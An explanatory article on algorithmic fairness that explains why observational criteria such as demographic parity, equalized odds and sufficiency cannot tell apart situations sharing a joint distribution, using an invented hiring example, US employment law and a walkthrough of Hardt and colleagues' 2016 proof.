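# Why statistical fairness criteria cannot distinguish situations with the same joint distribution

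## What is an observational fairness criterion?

Lenders, employers and courts use statistical predictions to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or bail. Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether such decisions discriminate, and much of the field's work involves numerical tests, called fairness criteria, that compare how a system treats different groups. An observational fairness criterion is a test whose result depends only on how often each combination of group, prediction and outcome occurs in the data. Most criteria in common use are observational. Machine learning researchers rediscovered such criteria decades after they first appeared. *Classification* (2023), a chapter of the fairness textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, traces them to the educational testing literature of the 1960s and 70s, where T. Anne Cleary asked whether a college entrance test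 predicted grades in the same way for Black and white students.

### A lender's table

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants and knows some features X of each one, such as income, past debts and years in the current job. The protected attribute A is the group membership, such as race or sex, on which the decision should not wrongly depend. Here A is either 0 or 1. A predictor turns the features into a score R, a number that rises with the estimated chance of repayment. The lender then uses a cutoff to turn the score into a decision Ŷ (read "Y-hat"). Applicants above the cutoff get the loan (Ŷ = 1), and the rest do not (Ŷ = 0). The outcome Y is what the system tries to predict, recorded as 1 for repayment and 0 for default.

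Refused applicants cannot repay the loan, so Y needs a definition that covers them too. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which proposed the criterion of equal opportunity, uses credit data in which a defaulter is anyone who failed to pay a debt on any account for at least 90 days within the next 18 to 24 months. A credit bureau can record this regardless of which lender made the loan.

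The joint distribution of A, Y and Ŷ is the full table of how often each combination of their values occurs. Three yes-or-no variables have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, so the table holds eight numbers, none of them negative, that sum to one. With invented figures it might look like this:

| | Repays, gets loan (Y = 1, Ŷ = 1) | Repays, refused (Y = 1, Ŷ = 0) | Defaults, gets loan (Y = 0, Ŷ = 1) | Defaults, refused (Y = 0, Ŷ = 0) |
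|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A = 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Group A = 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The top left cell means that 300 of the 1,000 applicants belong to group 0, keep up their payments and get the loan.

A table like this simplifies by treating a changing population as fixed. As *Classification* points out, the usual setup also assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome, although a loan on harsh terms can itself push a borrower into default. In the Berkeley lecture *Intro to observational fairness criteria*, Hardt (2017) called the set of variables "a fragile abstraction" because features carry measurement biases, people misreport group membership or analysts guess it, and the recorded outcome is often a poor stand-in for what the decision maker cares about. The rest of this section assumes that the table is correct and exactly known, because the problem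 discussed below does not depend on errors in it.

### Four criteria, eight numbers

Demographic parity holds when the decision is statistically independent of A, so that the lender accepts both groups at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The vertical bar means "given". Each group makes up half of the applicants. In group 0 the accepted share is (0.30 + 0.04) / 0.50, or 68 percent, and in group 1 it is (0.15 + 0.06) / 0.50, or 42 percent. The lender fails the criterion because these shares differ.

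One may doubt that it ought to pass. In the table 80 percent of group 0 repay and 40 percent of group 1, so a lender who foresaw every repayment perfectly, and lent to exactly those people, would violate demographic parity by a wide margin. Hardt and colleagues took this as a defect of the criterion and proposed equalized odds in its place. Equalized odds holds when the decision is independent of A given Y:

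P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

For y = 1, the equation compares true positive rates, the share of repayers who get a loan. This rate is 0.30 / 0.40 = 75 percent in group 0 and 0.15 / 0.20 = 75 percent in group 1. For y = 0, it compares false positive rates, the share of defaulters who get a loan. This rate is 0.04 / 0.10 = 40 percent in group 0 and 0.06 / 0.30 = 20 percent in group 1, so the lender also fails equalized odds.

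It does satisfy equal opportunity, which is the y = 1 half of equalized odds alone:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

The weaker requirement is based on the idea that people who will repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. It does not restrict how lenders treat people who will default.

Sufficiency turns the conditioning round. It starts from the score and compares outcomes, and it holds when Y is independent of A given R:

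P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 1), for every score r

Under sufficiency, a given score means the same chance of repayment in every group. Calibration by group also requires the score to equal that chance, so that in each group, 80 percent of the people with a score of 0.8 repay. Calibration by group implies sufficiency, and a simple relabeling turns scores that satisfy sufficiency into ones calibrated by group. Cleary's test for college entrance scores was a weaker version of sufficiency, restricted to linear prediction.

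The lender's table contains decisions and no finer scores, but we can treat the decision as a score with two values. Sufficiency then fails, because applicants who received the same decision repay at different rates in the two groups. Among applicants who got the loan, about 88 percent (0.30 / 0.34) repay in group 0 and about 71 percent (0.15 / 0.21) in group 1. The gap is wider among those refused, at 62.5 percent in group 0 and roughly 17 percent in group 1.

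Each of these verdicts came from adding and dividing the same eight numbers. A score with more possible values only adds cells to the table. The credit scores that Hardt and colleagues studied run from 300 to 850, which gives 551 whole-number values and, with two groups and two outcomes, 2,204 cells. If a score satisfies equalized odds, so does every decision made by applying a single cutoff to it. Sufficiency does not always carry over from score to decision, because the scores above the cutoff may be distributed differently in the two groups. The overall repayment rate above the cutoff can then differ between groups, even if each individual score has the same repayment rate in both.

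The literature has dozens of other criteria, most of them variants of these. Many authors call demographic parity "independence" and equalized odds "separation", and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still uses those headings for group fairness. When groups repay at different rates, equalized odds and sufficiency cannot both hold except in special cases.

### Oblivious and observational

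Hardt and colleagues call a property of a decision or score oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of (Y, A, Ŷ) or of (Y, A, R). All four criteria above are oblivious. The definition of obliviousness does not include the features X, the formula that turns them into a score, or how anyone arrived at that formula.

A criterion is observational if it depends only on the joint distribution of X, A, Y and the score or decision, or, in the wording of Hardt's lecture, if one can write it down as a probability statement about those variables. Every oblivious criterion is therefore observational, but an observational criterion can also depend on the features X. Suppose an auditor compares acceptance rates only among applicants with the same level of education. This test is not oblivious, because education is a feature, but it is observational, because the auditor could compute it from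 a large enough table of those variables.

Not every fairness criterion is observational. In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that similar individuals should receive similar treatment, which is now called individual fairness. Applying it to loans requires a measure of which applicants count as similar, and someone has to supply that measure because no table of frequencies contains it. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) found most of the proposed criteria to be observational, named individual fairness as the notable exception, and added that such alternatives had not yet gained traction.

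### Why auditors use such tests

Observational criteria are appealing largely because outsiders can check them. Companies rarely publish their scoring formulas or training data, so an outsider often has only the scores, outcomes and group membership. FICO's credit scoring formula, for example, is proprietary, but in their 2016 paper Hardt and colleagues could examine a sample of 301,536 scores from 2003 using only aggregate figures: the distribution of scores in each of four racial groups, the default rate at each score, and the size of each group. They found that, under a single cutoff for everybody, Black applicants who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants who would not default.

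Hiring offers a newer and much larger example. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4 million applications that one vendor's algorithms had assessed for 156 employers. About 26 percent of the applications from Black candidates went to positions where the results had an adverse impact on Black candidates by the standards of US employment law. Earlier work that pooled all of the vendor's data had found little adverse impact. The researchers found the disparity by analyzing each position separately, which replaced an oblivious comparison with one that uses a further recorded variable, the position. They describe access to data as the main obstacle to independent research of this kind, which makes tests with modest data requirements more valuable.

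Some laws now prescribe observational fairness criteria. New York City's rule *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* forbids employers to keep using an automated hiring tool whose last bias audit is more than a year old. For tools that select candidates, the audit must calculate at least the selection rate of each category of people and an impact ratio, which compares those rates. The impact ratio expresses demographic parity as a ratio, and calculating it doesn't require an outcome Y.

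Observational tests are also attractive because they don't require a theory of why the groups differ. Two analysts can disagree about the reasons for an income gap between groups and still calculate the same true positive rates. Hardt and colleagues considered this an advantage of oblivious tests. They argued that going further, even with access to the features, requires subjective interpretation or causal assumptions about particular features, and they wanted to avoid both.

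### Causal graphs, interventions and identifiability

Whether a lender or employer discriminates is at least partly a question about causes, and causal inference has a vocabulary for such questions.

A causal graph is a diagram with one point for each variable and arrows between the points. In the definition that Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) give in *Causal Inference*, an arrow represents a possible direct effect of one variable on another, a missing arrow represents the assumption that there is no direct effect, and the arrows never form a loop. For instance, the graph A → income → Y represents the assumption that group membership affects repayment only through income. Adding an arrow from A to Y would remove that assumption.

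An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and leaves all other mechanisms unchanged. On the graph, it removes every arrow that points into the variable. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes it do(X = x) to distinguish it from observing that X = x. High earners may repay more often than others, but a lender cannot infer from this what would happen if every applicant's income rose to the same level. Perhaps high earners also have steadier jobs, which the raise would not change.

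A quantity is unidentifiable when the available distribution does not determine it. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) defines a quantity as identifiable, under a given set of assumptions, if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution also give it the same value. Two such models that give different values are therefore enough to show that a quantity is unidentifiable.

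Pearl's standing example of diseases and symptoms, here with invented numbers, shows how two causal models can produce the same joint distribution. Half of a population has a disease, and a symptom appears in 90 percent of the sick and 10 percent of the healthy. In the first model, the disease causes the symptom, so a drug that suppresses the symptom in everyone leaves half the population sick. In the second model, the symptom appears in half the population and causes the disease, which occurs in 90 percent of people with the symptom and 10 percent of those without it. The four joint frequencies are the same in both models (0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45), but in the second the drug cuts the disease to 10 percent of the population. Without some assumption about the causal direction, the drug's effect cannot be identified from these frequencies.

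One of Pearl's opening examples of a causal question is whether data can prove an employer guilty of hiring discrimination. He holds that such questions cannot be answered from the data alone, or even from the distribution behind the data. Hardt and colleagues found the same limit in fairness criteria. In the paper that proposed equal opportunity, they asked how well "black box" tests like their own can identify discriminatory predictions. They constructed two scenarios that have the same joint distribution but seem to call for different judgments of fairness. Any test computed from that distribution must give the same result for both. They concluded that neither passing nor failing their criterion proves whether predictions are fair, and recommended using it to find and measure concerns that need further scrutiny. What differs between two situations with the same joint distribution, and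 how should anyone choose between fairness criteria that cannot distinguish them?

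## How can a single standard and a double standard produce the same table?

Hardt and colleagues built their two scenarios from scores that follow bell curves, and checking them takes some algebra. An invented hiring example shows the same thing with arithmetic alone. An employer receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. The outcome Y is whether an applicant is able to do the job, and the decision Ŷ is whether the employer hires that applicant. Suppose also that an auditor eventually learns the ability of every applicant, including those the employer refused. The auditor's records look like this:

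| | Hired, able | Hired, unable | Refused, able | Refused, unable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 480 | 120 | 80 | 320 |
| Group 0 | 240 | 60 | 140 | 560 |

Dividing each count by 2,000 gives the joint distribution of A, Y and Ŷ. Two employers with very different rules could have produced these records.

### World 1: a course

In World 1, the employer hires every applicant who has finished a training course and nobody else. Group 1 has 600 applicants who finished the course, and group 0 has 300. In both groups, 80 percent of those who finished can do the job, compared with 20 percent of those who didn't.

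The 600 finishers in group 1 therefore include 480 able and 120 unable people, and the 400 non-finishers include 80 able and 320 unable. In group 0, the 300 finishers include 240 able and 60 unable people, and the 700 non-finishers include 140 able and 560 unable. These are the auditor's eight numbers. The employer never looks at group membership and would gain nothing by looking, because finishers from both groups are equally likely to be able.

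### World 2: a test

World 2 has no course. Every applicant takes a test and gets a high, middle or low grade. The chance of each grade depends only on whether the applicant is able, so the test itself treats the groups alike:

| | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able applicants | 12/19 (63.2%) | 30/133 (22.6%) | 1/7 (14.3%) |
| Unable applicants | 3/31 (9.7%) | 60/341 (17.6%) | 8/11 (72.7%) |

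The employer hires people with high grades from both groups, but people with middle grades from group 1 only.

Group 0 has 380 able applicants and 620 unable ones. Of these, 380 × 12/19 = 240 able applicants and 620 × 3/31 = 60 unable ones get high grades. The employer hires them and refuses the other 140 able and 560 unable applicants. Group 1 has 560 able applicants and 440 unable ones, and the employer refuses only those with low grades. These are 560 × 1/7 = 80 able applicants and 440 × 8/11 = 320 unable ones, so the employer hires the other 480 able and 120 unable applicants. All eight counts of hires and refusals are the same as in World 1.

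The two employers nonetheless treat some people very differently. In World 2, the employer rejects about 86 able members of group 0 who have a middle grade, although it would have hired them with the same grade in group 1. This happens to nobody in World 1. The employer there rejects 140 able members of group 0, all of whom lack the course, but it also rejects every member of group 1 who lacks it.

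### The verdicts

Every criterion from the previous section can now be worked out once, for both worlds together.

| Quantity | Group 1 | Group 0 | Result in both worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring rate | 600/1,000 = 60% | 300/1,000 = 30% | Demographic parity fails |
| True positive rate | 480/560 = 85.7% | 240/380 = 63.2% | Equal opportunity fails |
| False positive rate | 120/440 = 27.3% | 60/620 = 9.7% | Equalized odds fails on this half as well |
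| Able among the hired | 480/600 = 80% | 240/300 = 80% | Sufficiency holds |
| Able among the refused | 80/400 = 20% | 140/700 = 20% | Sufficiency holds |

Ability is more common in group 1 (56 percent) than in group 0 (38 percent), so the conflict between sufficiency and equalized odds is expected.

Less familiar measures also fail to distinguish the two worlds. In both worlds, the employer makes the right decision for 80 percent of the applicants in each group, and the number of people wrongly hired for each able person refused is 1.5 in group 1 and about 0.43 in group 0. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Deborah Hellman regards this kind of difference as suggestive of unfairness, but any such suggestion applies equally to both employers.

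The reason fits on one line. Write P₁ and P₂ for the joint distributions in the two worlds, and C for any criterion that takes a joint distribution and returns a verdict:

If P₁ = P₂, then C(P₁) = C(P₂).

Any criterion computed only from the joint distribution gives the same result for two situations that share that distribution. This applies to criteria that nobody has proposed yet, and to everything that *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) calls classification parity, a family that includes equality between groups in any measure computed from each group's two-by-two table of decisions and outcomes. A larger sample doesn't help, because even ten million applicants would only give more precise estimates of the same eight proportions. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) says that fairness notions that rely on association cannot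 uncover the mechanisms behind unfairness "even with unlimited data".

The auditor's table in this example omits the course and the grades, so the example concerns only oblivious criteria. Whether recording such features would help is a separate question.

The argument also needs a further premise to become an objection to any particular criterion. Someone who thinks the two employers are equally fair, or equally unfair, can accept the identical verdicts. So can someone who treats a criterion as a warning sign, or as only one requirement of fairness among several. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Brian Hedden considers calibration within groups necessary for fairness. Both worlds meet that requirement if the decision to hire counts as a score of 0.8 and the decision to refuse as a score of 0.2, but meeting a necessary condition does not show that either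 employer is fair. The argument is a problem for anyone who believes that one employer discriminates and the other does not, and who also wants a single table-based criterion to determine whether each is fair.

### Where the fractions come from

The grade probabilities are contrived, but the method for choosing them is general. An able applicant's chance of a high grade must equal group 0's true positive rate, 240/380 = 12/19, because group 0 applicants need a high grade to be accepted. The chance of a high or middle grade must equal group 1's true positive rate, 480/560 = 6/7. The chance of a middle grade is the difference, 30/133. For unable applicants, the same subtraction with the false positive rates gives 3/11 − 3/31 = 60/341.

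Any table in which one group has both the higher true positive rate and the higher false positive rate can always be reproduced exactly by a single three-grade test with a more lenient cutoff for that group. An employer's records that show this pattern are therefore compatible with group-specific cutoffs on an evenhanded test, even if the employer did something else.

### Both employers are being accurate

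Each employer's rule is the most accurate one available given the information that employer has. Asking whether the rule makes business sense therefore doesn't expose the World 2 employer, even though one might expect a prejudiced employer to turn away good workers by mistake.

If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the most accurate rule accepts a person whenever the chance of a good outcome is above one half, a standard result that *Classification* states in its treatment of optimal prediction. In World 1 the chance of ability is 80 percent for finishers and 20 percent for the rest, in both groups, so the employer should hire the finishers. In World 2 the chance depends on the grade and also on the group:

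| Grade | Group 1: able / unable | Chance of ability | Group 0: able / unable | Chance of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 353.7 / 42.6 | 89% | 240 / 60 | 80% |
| Middle | 126.3 / 77.4 | 62% | 85.7 / 109.1 | 44% |
| Low | 80 / 320 | 20% | 54.3 / 450.9 | 11% |

(The fractions of people are averages; the eight totals are whole numbers.)

A middle grade is weak evidence of ability because it is only slightly more common among able applicants than among unable ones. It raises the estimated probability that an applicant is able from a starting rate of 56 percent to 62 percent in group 1, and from 38 percent to 44 percent in group 0. An employer who cares only about accuracy will therefore hire applicants with middle grades from group 1 and reject those from group 0, because only group 1's estimate is above one half.

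Both employers are right about 1,600 of their 2,000 applicants. If the World 2 employer ignored group membership, the most accurate rule would be to hire everyone with a high or middle grade, since about 53 percent of all middle-grade applicants are able. That rule would be right about 78.8 percent of applicants, compared with 80 percent under the double standard.

The tables can match even when the employers weigh the two mistakes unequally. Corbett-Davies and Goel derive the best cutoff for any set of costs and benefits. In a simple case where only mistakes matter, it equals the cost of a bad hire divided by the sum of the costs of a bad hire and a missed good one. The World 2 rule remains optimal while this cutoff is between 44 and 62 percent, and the World 1 rule while it is between 20 and 80 percent. If a bad hire cost twice as much as a missed good one, the cutoff would be about 67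 percent. The World 2 employer would then stop hiring people with middle grades from group 1, while the World 1 employer would change nothing, so the tables would differ.

### Two meanings of "double standard"

So far "double standard" has meant different cutoffs on the same test, but economists often use it to mean requiring a different probability of success from each group. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, follow the economist Gary Becker in defining discrimination this way. By that definition, the World 2 employer has one standard, since it hires everyone who is more likely than not to be able and refuses everyone who is less likely than not to be able.

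Economists call what this employer does statistical discrimination, the explicit use of a protected attribute to pursue some unprejudiced goal. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of car insurers who charge men more because men have more accidents. Becker's definition is meant to capture taste-based discrimination, in which an employer sacrifices profit to avoid dealing with a group.

The usual tests for discrimination conflict here, and their results are the same in both worlds. A benchmark test compares how often each group gets a favorable decision. It indicates discrimination against group 0, whose rate is 30 percent, compared with 60 percent for the other group. An outcome test compares how often the favorable decisions turn out well, and it shows no discrimination because the success rate is 80 percent in each group. Gaebler and Goel combine the two tests and infer discrimination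 only when the group with the lower decision rate also has the higher success rate, so their test would show no evidence against either employer. Under Becker's definition, that result is correct for both employers, but for a reader who objects to unequal grade cutoffs, the test fails to detect discrimination by the World 2 employer.

The difficulty remains even if we adopt Becker's definition. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, constructed two hypothetical situations in which police search drivers for contraband. In both, officers search 71 percent of "red" drivers and 64 percent of "blue" ones, and find contraband in 39 percent and 44 percent of those searches. In the first situation, officers search red drivers who have at least a 30 percent chance of carrying contraband and blue drivers who have at least a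 35 percent chance, so the red group faces the harsher rule. In the second, the red threshold is still 30 percent but the blue threshold is 25 percent, so the blue group faces the harsher rule. The rates still match because guilty and innocent blue drivers are easier to tell apart in the second situation. The benchmark and outcome tests indicate discrimination against red drivers in both situations, although in the second the police are discriminating against blue drivers.

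These two situations match less closely than the two in the hiring example. The curves that Simoiu and colleagues used imply that about 39 percent of all blue drivers carry contraband in the first situation and about 34 percent in the second. An auditor who knew what was in the unsearched cars could tell the situations apart. Real police records don't include that information, so the weaker match is enough to mislead an outside investigator.

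### The law separates the rules

If the two groups are races or sexes, US employment law treats these employers differently. Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*, forbids employers to use "different cutoff scores" on employment tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, which is what the World 2 rule does. The employer probably couldn't defend the rule by showing that it is accurate, because the statute also rules out business necessity as a defense to a claim of intentional discrimination.

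World 1 falls under the provisions on disparate impact, which concern neutral practices with unequal effects. Its course requirement gives group 0 half the hiring rate of group 1. The employer may keep the requirement by showing that it is job related and consistent with business necessity, but a complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a suitable alternative. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which Corbett-Davies and Goel summarize, the company required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule shut out most Black employees and had little to do with job performance, and the Supreme Court held it illegal whatever the company's motive. The course in World 1 separates a group in which 80 percent are able from one in which 20 percent are, and Duke Power lacked evidence of this kind.

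A lawful decision can still be unfair, so World 1 is not necessarily fair. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of economic work, describes Bohren, Hull and Imas's distinction between direct discrimination, which occurs in the decision under study, and systemic discrimination, which can include discrimination earlier in people's lives or in other spheres. World 2 contains direct discrimination. World 1 does not, but it may well contain systemic discrimination, depending on why group 0 finished the course half as often.

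Different histories are compatible with 600 finishers in one group and 300 in the other. Perhaps the course was free and open to everyone, and members of group 0 mostly preferred other work. Perhaps the college turned them away, or charged fees that past discrimination had left them unable to pay. In that case the employer may be compounding an earlier injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Hellman the view that compounding an injustice gives the employer a moral reason against the practice, though other reasons can outweigh it. Or the employer may have picked the requirement because few members of group 0 would meet it. *Classification* warns that an ill-intentioned decision maker could impose excessive educational requirements, knowing that education is unevenly distributed.

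## How does the original proof work?

The hiring example matched two employers on a yes-or-no decision. The proof that Hardt and colleagues gave in 2016 matches two scenarios on two scores at once. The scenarios have different structures, and in each one they find the most accurate score and the most accurate score that satisfies equalized odds. The joint distribution of these two scores, the group and the outcome is the same in both scenarios. Hardt and colleagues left this result out of the conference version of their paper and referred readers to a longer manuscript.

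The group A and the outcome Y take the values −1 and 1 here, instead of 0 and 1, to keep the formulas short. N(m, 1) stands for a random number from a bell curve with mean m and variance 1. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 50 percent, σ(2) is about 88 percent and σ(−2) is about 12 percent. If the odds of an event are e^z to 1, its probability is σ(z).

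### Scenario I: a driving record

An insurer wants to know which applicants drive safely (Y = 1). Feature X1 is a stand-in for group membership. Hardt and colleagues suggest the languages an applicant speaks at home, or a great-great-grandfather's profession. It says nothing about Y to someone who already knows A. Feature X2 is the applicant's driving record, which depends on the group only through Y: safe drivers have the same spread of records in both groups, and so do unsafe drivers. The equations are:

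- P(A = 1) = 1/2, and X1 = A
- P(Y = 1 | A = a) = σ(2a)
- X2 = Y + N(0, 1)
- R* = X1 + X2 = A + X2
- R̃ = X2

In group 1, 88 percent of applicants drive safely, compared with 12 percent in group −1. Safe drivers' records average 1 and unsafe drivers' records average −1, with enough noise for the two to overlap. R* ("R-star") is the most accurate score available, and R̃ ("R-tilde") is the most accurate one that satisfies equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues consider R̃ the intuitively fair choice in this scenario because it is just the driving record. R* adjusts that record with a bonus or penalty for group membership, which they say seems to be "profiling".

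### Scenario II: wealth

A lender wants to know which applicants will repay (Y = 1). The only feature is X3, the applicant's wealth, which differs between the groups and which alone determines the chance of repayment:

- P(A = 1) = 1/2
- Given A = a, X3 comes from N(a + 1, 1) with probability σ(2a) and from N(a − 1, 1) with probability σ(−2a)
- P(Y = 1 | X3 = x) = σ(2x)
- R* = X3
- R̃ = X3 − A

Wealth is measured on an arbitrary scale that can go below zero. In group 1, wealth follows a bell curve centered on 2 for 88 percent of applicants and one centered on 0 for the other 12 percent. In group −1, it follows a bell curve centered on −2 for 88 percent of applicants and the same curve centered on 0 for the other 12 percent. Group 1 is much richer on average, but two applicants with the same wealth are equally likely to repay, whatever their groups.

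The most accurate score is now wealth itself. Hardt and colleagues think using this score does not seem directly discriminatory, but it violates equalized odds. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender has to subtract a point from the score of every member of group 1 and add a point to the score of every member of group −1. Hardt and colleagues call this adjustment a form of "corrective discrimination".

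The causal graph for Scenario I is A → Y → X2 with an additional arrow A → X1, and the graph for Scenario II is A → X3 → Y.

### Proving that the distributions match

Proposition 6.1 of the manuscript is the claim that A, Y, R* and R̃ have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. The easiest way to prove it is to split the distribution of the first three variables into factors, as Kilbertus and colleagues did in 2017:

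P(A, R*, Y) = P(A) × P(R* | A) × P(Y | R*, A)

If each factor is the same in both scenarios, so is the product. (Readers who compare the two papers should know that Kilbertus and colleagues write X1 for the variable that appears here as X3.)

The factor P(A) is one half for each group in both scenarios.

In Scenario I, R* = A + X2 = A + Y + N(0, 1). In group a, the outcome Y is 1 with probability σ(2a), and R* is then drawn from N(a + 1, 1). Otherwise, with probability σ(−2a), Y is −1 and R* is drawn from N(a − 1, 1). In Scenario II, R* is wealth, which is generated with the same probabilities and distributions, so P(R* | A) is the same in both scenarios.

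That leaves the chance of a good outcome given both R* and A. In Scenario II it is σ(2R*) by construction, in either group. In Scenario I we have to calculate it with Bayes' rule: the odds after seeing a driving record equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that record is for a safe driver than for an unsafe one. The odds beforehand are σ(2a)/σ(−2a) = e^(2a). For a record of x, the likelihood ratio is

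exp(−(x − 1)²/2) / exp(−(x + 1)²/2) = e^(2x),

because (x + 1)² − (x − 1)² = 4x. Multiplying gives odds of e^(2a + 2x), which is e^(2R*), so the probability is σ(2R*). The group no longer appears separately, because R* already includes everything that group membership reveals about the outcome. All three factors therefore match.

R̃ is now easy. It equals R* − A in Scenario I because R* = A + X2, and it equals R* − A in Scenario II by definition. A quantity calculated by the same formula from variables with the same joint distribution cannot differ between the scenarios, and this completes the proof. (In the printed proof, the chance of outcome y in Scenario I is proportional to exp(2y(x1 + x2)), where it should be exp(y(x1 + x2)). The version by Kilbertus and colleagues has the right probability, and the slip does not affect the result.)

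In Scenario I, the outcome determines which of the group's two bell curves a person's score is drawn from. In Scenario II, the score comes first, and the outcome is then drawn with a probability that depends on the score. These procedures give the same frequencies if that probability, at each score, equals the chance that such a score came from the higher curve. At a score of 0.5 in group 1, the higher curve has a height of 0.114 and the lower one a height of 0.042, after multiplying each by its share of the group. In group −1, the heights are 0.042 and 0.015. The ratio is about 2.72 to 1 in both groups, so a score of 0.5 has a 73 percent chance of having come from the higher curve. The probability used in Scenario II, σ(2 × 0.5), is also 73 percent.

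The same method works for other numbers, including gaps in the outcome less extreme than 88 to 12 percent. If 70 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other drive safely, the best score in Scenario I is X2 plus half the logarithm of the group's odds, which adds 0.42 for the first group and subtracts 0.20 for the other. In the matching Scenario II, each group's distribution of wealth is identical to its distribution of this score, and the chance of repayment is again σ(2X3). The method doesn't require bell curves either. Any score that includes all the information in A about Y can serve as the wealth variable of a Scenario II, and every fully optimal score has this property.

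### Why each score is the best of its kind

The proposition also includes the claim that, however a decision maker weighs the two kinds of mistake, the best rule is a cutoff on R*, and the best rule that satisfies equalized odds is a cutoff on R̃. Without this optimality claim, a critic could object that the scores are artificial and that no competent insurer or lender would use them.

The proof above showed that the chance of a good outcome, given everything the decision maker knows, is σ(2R*) in both scenarios. This chance rises with R*, so accepting everyone whose chance exceeds some level is the same as accepting everyone whose R* exceeds some cutoff.

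For R̃, Hardt and colleagues argue that in Scenario I a score satisfying equalized odds cannot depend on X1, since the driving record is independent of the group given Y, and any use of X1 would bring back a dependence. This is slightly too strong. Suppose the insurer accepts members of group 1 whose record is above 1 or below −1. This accepts 52.3 percent of the safe drivers in that group and, by symmetry, 52.3 percent of the unsafe ones. If the insurer also accepts each member of group −1 by a lottery with probability 52.3 percent, its rule uses both X1 and group membership and still satisfies equalized odds. The rule is useless for prediction, but it shows that equalized odds permits some use of X1, so the argument has to be about which rule is best.

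An earlier part of the same manuscript contains a safer argument. An ROC curve plots a score's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible cutoff. Each group has its own curve. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point on this plot. That point cannot be above either group's best curve, so the lower curve limits accuracy at every false positive rate.

In Scenario I, everyone in a group has the same A and X1, so only the driving record, X2, distinguishes its members. The likelihood ratio at record x is e^(2x), which rises with x. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a cutoff on the record therefore gives the highest true positive rate for any given false positive rate. Records have the same distribution given Y in both groups, so a single cutoff gives both groups the same true and false positive rates, and no rule satisfying equalized odds can do better.

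Wealth has the same joint distribution with A and Y as the insurer's R*, so the lender in Scenario II is in the same position as an insurer who knows only R* and A. The best correction is therefore also the same, R* − A.

Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that the best rule under any oblivious criterion can be built from only the best unconstrained score and the group. If a rule also uses other features, one can replace each person's features with those of a random person with the same score and group. The score already contains all the information the features provide about Y, so the swap leaves the joint distribution of A, Y and the decision unchanged. The new rule uses only the score and the group, has the same error rates as the old one, and satisfies the same oblivious criteria.

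### The rates at a cutoff of zero

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best cutoff is 0 for either score. For R*, this means accepting people who are more likely than not to have a good outcome. The rates follow from the means of the bell curves. The mean of R* is A + Y, which is 2 for people in group 1 with a good outcome, −2 for people in group −1 with a bad outcome, and 0 for everyone else. The mean of R̃ is Y in both groups.

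| Cutoff 0 | True positive rate, group 1 | True positive rate, group −1 | False positive rate, group 1 | False positive rate, group −1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R* | 97.7% | 50% | 50% | 2.3% | 92.0% |
| R̃ | 84.1% | 84.1% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 84.1% |

With R*, an able member of group −1 (a safe driver or a reliable borrower) has an even chance of being accepted, while an equally able member of group 1 is almost certain to be accepted. R̃ removes this difference but lowers accuracy by about 8 percentage points in each group.

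The two scores lead to different decisions for 160 of every 1,000 people in each group. In group −1, these 160 have an R* between −1 and 0, and only R̃ gets them accepted; about 41 of them have a good outcome. In group 1, the 160 have an R* between 0 and 1, and only R* gets them accepted; about 120 of them have a good outcome. These figures are the same for the insurer's drivers and the lender's borrowers.

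### One applicant, two stories

Since R* = R̃ + A, an applicant from group −1 with R̃ = 0.5 has an R* of −0.5, and the chance of a good outcome is σ(−1), or 27 percent. A decision maker who uses R* refuses the application, and one who uses R̃ accepts it. These results are the same whichever scenario holds.

In Scenario I, the applicant is a driver from group −1 with a record of 0.5, somewhat better than the midpoint between typical safe and unsafe drivers. A driver from group 1 with the same record has an R* of 1.5 and a 95 percent chance of driving safely. An insurer that uses R* accepts the driver from group 1 and refuses the applicant, although their records are identical. If it used R̃, it would accept both.

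In Scenario II, the applicant has a wealth of −0.5, and the lender accepts them under R̃ only because R̃ adds a point for belonging to group −1. An applicant from group 1 with a wealth of 0.5 is richer and has a 73 percent chance of repaying, but R̃ subtracts a point, which leaves −0.5, and the lender refuses the loan. With R*, the lender would lend to the richer applicant and refuse the poorer one.

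The roles of the scores have therefore changed places:

| | Scenario I | Scenario II |
|---|---|---|
| R* | Driving record plus a group term | Wealth alone |
| R̃ | Driving record alone | Wealth minus a group term |

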